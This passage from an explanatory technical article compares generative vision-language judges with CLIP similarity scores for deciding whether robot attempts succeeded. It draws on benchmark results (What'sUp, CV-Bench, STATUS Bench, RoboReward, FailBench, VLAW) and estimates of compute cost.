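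A final check affects learning least, provided that its result isn't used in training. The robot then can't learn which near misses pass, and an engineer can move the arm out of view and compare several sentences, as in the door tests. Training the robot on the attempts that pass would turn the check back into a reward. Even a separate check can be wrong. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On recorded drawer attempts, this test accepted 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures. If the two were equally common, 55% of the accepted attempts would be wrong-drawer failures.

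## Whether generative vision-language judges do better

For the final check on a robot's attempt, an engineer can replace the cosine with a generative vision-language model, the kind behind chatbots that accept pictures. The engineer shows the model the camera frames and asks whether the drawer is open. The model acts as a judge, answering yes or no or rating the attempt on a scale.

The judge's image encoder computes patch features, but no pooling step merges them into one vector. A small connecting network turns them into vectors that a language model can process alongside words, and the language model reads them together with the instruction. If the vectors are $\mathbf{p}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{p}_N$, a yes-or-no judge gives the goal score

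$$
s=P(\text{yes}\mid\mathbf{p}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{p}_N,\ \text{instruction})
$$

This design removes two causes of CLIP's failure. The patch features can preserve the order of the block and the bowl even where a pooled embedding would lose it. The design also doesn't rely on a caption embedding that already points in the right direction, because the word "left" can change how the language model combines the patches that show the two objects.

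A judge can also often take larger images than CLIP. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), Cui, Yang and colleagues let the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL process up to about a million pixels per image, 20 times as many as CLIP's usual 224 by 224. At that resolution, a 2 cm drawer gap in the one-metre view from above would be about 20 pixels wide instead of 4.5.

Generative judges may still fail for other reasons. Many use an image encoder first trained contrastively, which rewards patch features only for helping the pooled embedding match a caption. If the patch features lack a detail, the language model can't restore it. CLIP-blind pairs don't show how often this happens, because they were chosen by their pooled embeddings. The language model also has biases, such as favouring one answer whatever the picture shows.

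### Left and right

Generative models tell left from right far better than CLIP does on simple photographs. Cui, Yang and colleagues tested small open-weight models on the furniture photographs from What'sUp and on CV-Bench, a benchmark with more varied scenes. They also looked for the source of the models' answers.

A vision transformer attaches a position code to every patch, giving its row and column. The researchers mirrored the columns in this code but left every pixel in place, so a patch at the left edge of the picture carried the code for the right edge. They checked whether the model answered as it did for an actually flipped photograph. The last two columns of the table show how often the answers agreed before and after this edit. All figures are percentages, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

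| Model | What'sUp, left/right correct | CV-Bench, left/right correct | Agrees with flipped photo, code unchanged | Agrees with flipped photo, code mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.1 | 73.1 | 46.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.0 | 90.1 | 8.6 | 93.2 |
| InternVL3-2B | 98.1 | 72.1 | 19.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99.0 | 93.2 | 6.3 | 89.6 |

Mirroring the positions inside the language model instead changed less than 3% of the answers that had correctly changed when the image itself was flipped. Giving every column the same position code in the image encoder lowered the three tested models' scores on CV-Bench to between 48% and 50%. The left-right information therefore comes mainly from the image encoder, and the language model can use it. This fits Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's finding that CLIP's patch features contain information about how objects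 are arranged.

Mirroring the code also disrupts the models in other ways. Shifting it sideways by half the image instead changed about 80% of the same answers. But the order of the two objects does matter, because random rearrangements of the columns changed more answers when they reversed that order than when they kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points.

The remaining errors often involve binding. In the three models examined, 64% to 93% of wrong answers about left-right and up-down stayed the same when the researchers swapped the two objects in the question. For example, a model might say that the block is left of the bowl and also that the bowl is left of the block. It could be failing to find the objects, or judging the first object's position in the picture and ignoring the second.

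What'sUp always tests where the small object is relative to the furniture, so a model can do well without tracking which object is being located relative to the other. Most of Hoehing and colleagues' captions differ only in which object comes first, which may explain why they found ordinary generative models close to chance on their photograph pairs. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored nearly perfectly. The researchers found that the weaker models mainly had difficulty reasoning about the relation, not locating the objects.

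Better reasoning can help without changing the image encoder. Cui, Yang and colleagues took SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained further on spatial tasks, and combined its language model with the image encoder from the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The combination kept the full gain in accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial questions. The result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the original encoder already supplied more spatial information than the original language model used.

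### Open and closed, on and off

Results on object states are weaker, although the published figures come from older models. STATUS Bench, by Ukai and Kurita with a third colleague, contains 404 pairs of video frames that differ mainly in the state of one object, such as a slightly open door and a fully open one. For each pair, the model has to choose the right description for each frame, the right frame for each description, and the change that took place, from four options. The strict score counts a pair only if all five answers are right, which guessing achieves with probability

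$$
0.5^4\times0.25\approx1.6\%
$$

The table shows the strict score for five of the eight models. The first column covers only frame choice, where the model must pick the correct frame for both descriptions. The last two columns split the strict score by how much the two frames differ. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Both frames right | All five answers right | Slight difference | Significant difference |
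|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| NVILA | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 15.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32.7 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 15.8 |

All six open-weight models except Qwen2.5-VL were close to chance. GPT-4o did better on positional states, such as open and closed (17.4%), than on functional ones, such as on and off (5.6%).

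The strict score understates how well the models would do in most robot tasks, because scoring a goal doesn't require five consistent answers. The part of the test closest to goal scoring is choosing the frame that matches a description. GPT-4o got 71.5% of these individual choices right, compared with 50% for guessing, which is still a high error rate for deciding whether a door has closed.

Most of the wrong answers show a bias towards one option: in 92.7% of them, the model gave the same letter for both frames or both descriptions. Ukai and Kurita therefore looked at the probabilities behind the letters in Qwen2.5-VL. If the model answered "A" for both frames, they assigned "A" to the frame where that answer had the higher probability and "B" to the other. This gave the right pair of descriptions in 73.8% of cases. The result is less impressive than it looks, because forcing the two answers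 to differ raises the success rate of guessing from 25% to 50%. Still, it shows that the model's probabilities reflected many differences that were missing from its answers.

This is the same problem as the caption bias $b$ in the Winoground formula, and a similar correction applies. An engineer who can read the judge's probabilities could compare the probability of "yes" for the final frame with that for the first frame. Further training on Ukai and Kurita's much larger set of 13 million descriptions helped less, raising Qwen2.5-VL's strict score only from 5.4% to 7.2%.

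### Rating whole attempts

*RoboReward* tests judges on videos of real robots. The judge is given the instruction and a video of the attempt, and it outputs a score from 1 to 5. A 5 means the final state meets every requirement, a 4 means it misses one minor requirement, and a 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed.

Public robot recordings mostly show successes, so the researchers made failures and near misses from them in two ways. They kept the video and had language models write a new instruction that the robot had fulfilled only partly or not at all. For example, a robot that put a pepper in a pot has made only partial progress towards putting it on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. To these they added attempts from RoboArena, a collection in which robots had failed naturally and people had scored the results. A person checked each of the 2,831 test examples.

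The table gives the average distance between the judge's score and the correct one for seven of the 22 models, so lower is better. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2.

| Judge | All data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
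| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 | 1.44 |

No model was best on every set of recordings. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set and 1.37 on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.37 on one and 1.49 on another. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error overall, but its error was 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot. An engineer therefore can't rely on the overall ranking to choose a judge for a particular robot and camera. The newest proprietary models in the comparison date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

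RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B after further training on 45,072 scored attempts. Its image encoder stayed frozen during that training, so the drop in error from 0.89 to 0.67 came entirely from changes to the later layers. Part of the gain may just come from learning to use the five-point scale.

The artificial failures helped mainly on test data made in the same way. Trained without them, the smaller RoboReward 4B had an overall error of 1.45 instead of 0.85, but on RoboArena its error was 0.80 without them and 0.81 with them. The researchers conclude that natural failures from a single type of robot don't prepare a judge for other robots. But the model may also have learned to recognise the particular kinds of artificial failure it was trained on, which may not include a gripper that closes 1 cm beside the block.

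Trials on a real robot arm are better evidence that the judge is useful. The robot was trained on two tasks, with one reward at the end of each attempt, and its success rate was measured over 20 trials.

| Reward | Toy moved onto towel (%) | Drawer opened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |

Each trial counts for 5 points, so RoboReward 8B and the person differ by only two trials on the drawer task. The gap between the two judges is much larger, and it fits the simulation results, where robots trained with lower-error judges generally performed better.

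*FailBench* (2026) tests whether judges can recognise failed attempts, three-quarters of which happened naturally. The judges were nearly always right when an object's motion showed the outcome, but close to chance when success depended on whether two things had made contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model exceeded a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. These results suggest that a judge should usually detect that a lifted gripper has left the block on the table, but may miss that a peg is resting on the rim of its hole.

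*FailBench* also found that models trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they came from. RoboReward's training improved results on its own benchmark, but the test examples there came from the same collections as the training examples, although with different instructions. Specialised training may therefore help mostly on data similar to the training data.

### When the judge says yes too easily

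The models in *FailBench* tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with Qwen3-VL-4B in *VLAW*. They showed it 16 frames from each attempt and asked whether the robot had completed the task. The original model wasn't accurate enough, so they trained it further on labelled attempts by their own robot, then compared its answers with human labels for 40 attempts.

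| Actual outcome | Judge said yes | Judge said no |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge accepted 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. The proportion would be worse for a robot that rarely succeeds. On their hardest task, drawing a circle, the robot initially succeeded 22% of the time. At the same error rates, the share of accepted attempts that were real successes would be

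$$
\frac{0.22\times\frac{15}{22}}{0.22\times\frac{15}{22}+0.78\times\frac{8}{18}}\approx0.30
$$

Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false positives. The stricter rule can't recover any of the seven successes the judge missed, and it may cause the judge to miss more.

Missed successes do little harm in their method, because they can replace a rejected video by generating another. They used a second network to generate 500 videos per task of what the robot might do, and trained the robot to imitate the attempts that the judge accepted. After two rounds, the average success rate over five tasks had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a robot trained only on its own real successes. They didn't test the method without the threshold, so we don't know how much it contributed to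 the gain. The threshold of 0.8 is also specific to this judge and these tasks, and another judge would need its own labelled attempts to set one.

The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists two other judges from 2026 that use related remedies. RARM makes its progress reward depend on confidence, and DenseReward learns from synthesised failures. Wording also remains a problem. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an open judge of robot success, cites a benchmark on judges that give the same attempt contradictory rewards when the instruction is paraphrased.

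### The cost of a verdict

CLIP's main advantage over a judge is speed. In the test by Hoehing and colleagues, most CLIP-type models finished within a few minutes on a single older graphics processor. Models accessed over the internet took 1 to 2.5 hours, or a few seconds per question, and the reasoning models were the slowest. That time includes network delays, and a small judge on a local machine could be much faster.

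The table shows how these differences add up over a million frames of training, scored one after another. The first two rows use the times Zhang and colleagues reported for CLIP and a captioning pipeline. The 5 seconds for a judge is an assumption based on the test above, and the last row assumes attempts of 70 steps, the maximum in RoboReward's robot trials.

| Method | Time per call | Calls | Total time |
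|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on every frame | 5 ms | 1,000,000 | 1.4 hours |
| Captioning pipeline on every frame | 2 s | 1,000,000 | 23 days |
| Judge on every frame | 5 s | 1,000,000 | 58 days |
| Judge once per attempt | 5 s | 14,286 | 20 hours |

Running many calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. RoboReward's real-robot trials needed far fewer calls, because they lasted 6,000 steps per task, or about 86 attempts if each ran to its limit. At 5 seconds per verdict, judging those attempts would take about seven minutes per task.

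A score that takes little compute can save time by screening out obvious failures before the judge runs. In the invented example from earlier, a success scores 0.270, a near miss 0.268 and an untouched scene 0.200, with noise of 0.01. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 70 achieve nothing, 20 end in a near miss and 10 succeed. A threshold of 0.257 rejects practically all of the 70 and passes about 17 near misses and 9 successes. The judge then has to evaluate 26 attempts instead of 100, but about one success is missed. If most attempts end in near misses, the screening saves little time.

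The cheap score can also guide the robot during an attempt while the judge decides on the main reward at the end. In the earlier example, rewarding changes in the score gave 0.068 for hovering at a near miss and 0.070 for success. Suppose the judge adds 1 whenever it says yes, with the error rates that Guo and colleagues measured before they raised the threshold. The average rewards become

$$
0.068+\tfrac{8}{18}\approx0.51\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.070+\tfrac{15}{22}\approx0.75
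$$

Success now receives clearly more reward on average, even with an unreliable judge. But if the judge always accepts one kind of near miss, that near miss receives almost as much reward as success, and training will reinforce it.

Both arrangements need a score that takes little compute and carries some information about the goal. CLIP might distinguish an untouched drawer from a wide-open one well enough, but for "the block is left of the bowl" its native score would add little more than noise. For a goal like that, an object detector or the patch-based spatial moment would be a better first stage, and the judge would run only at the end of the attempt.
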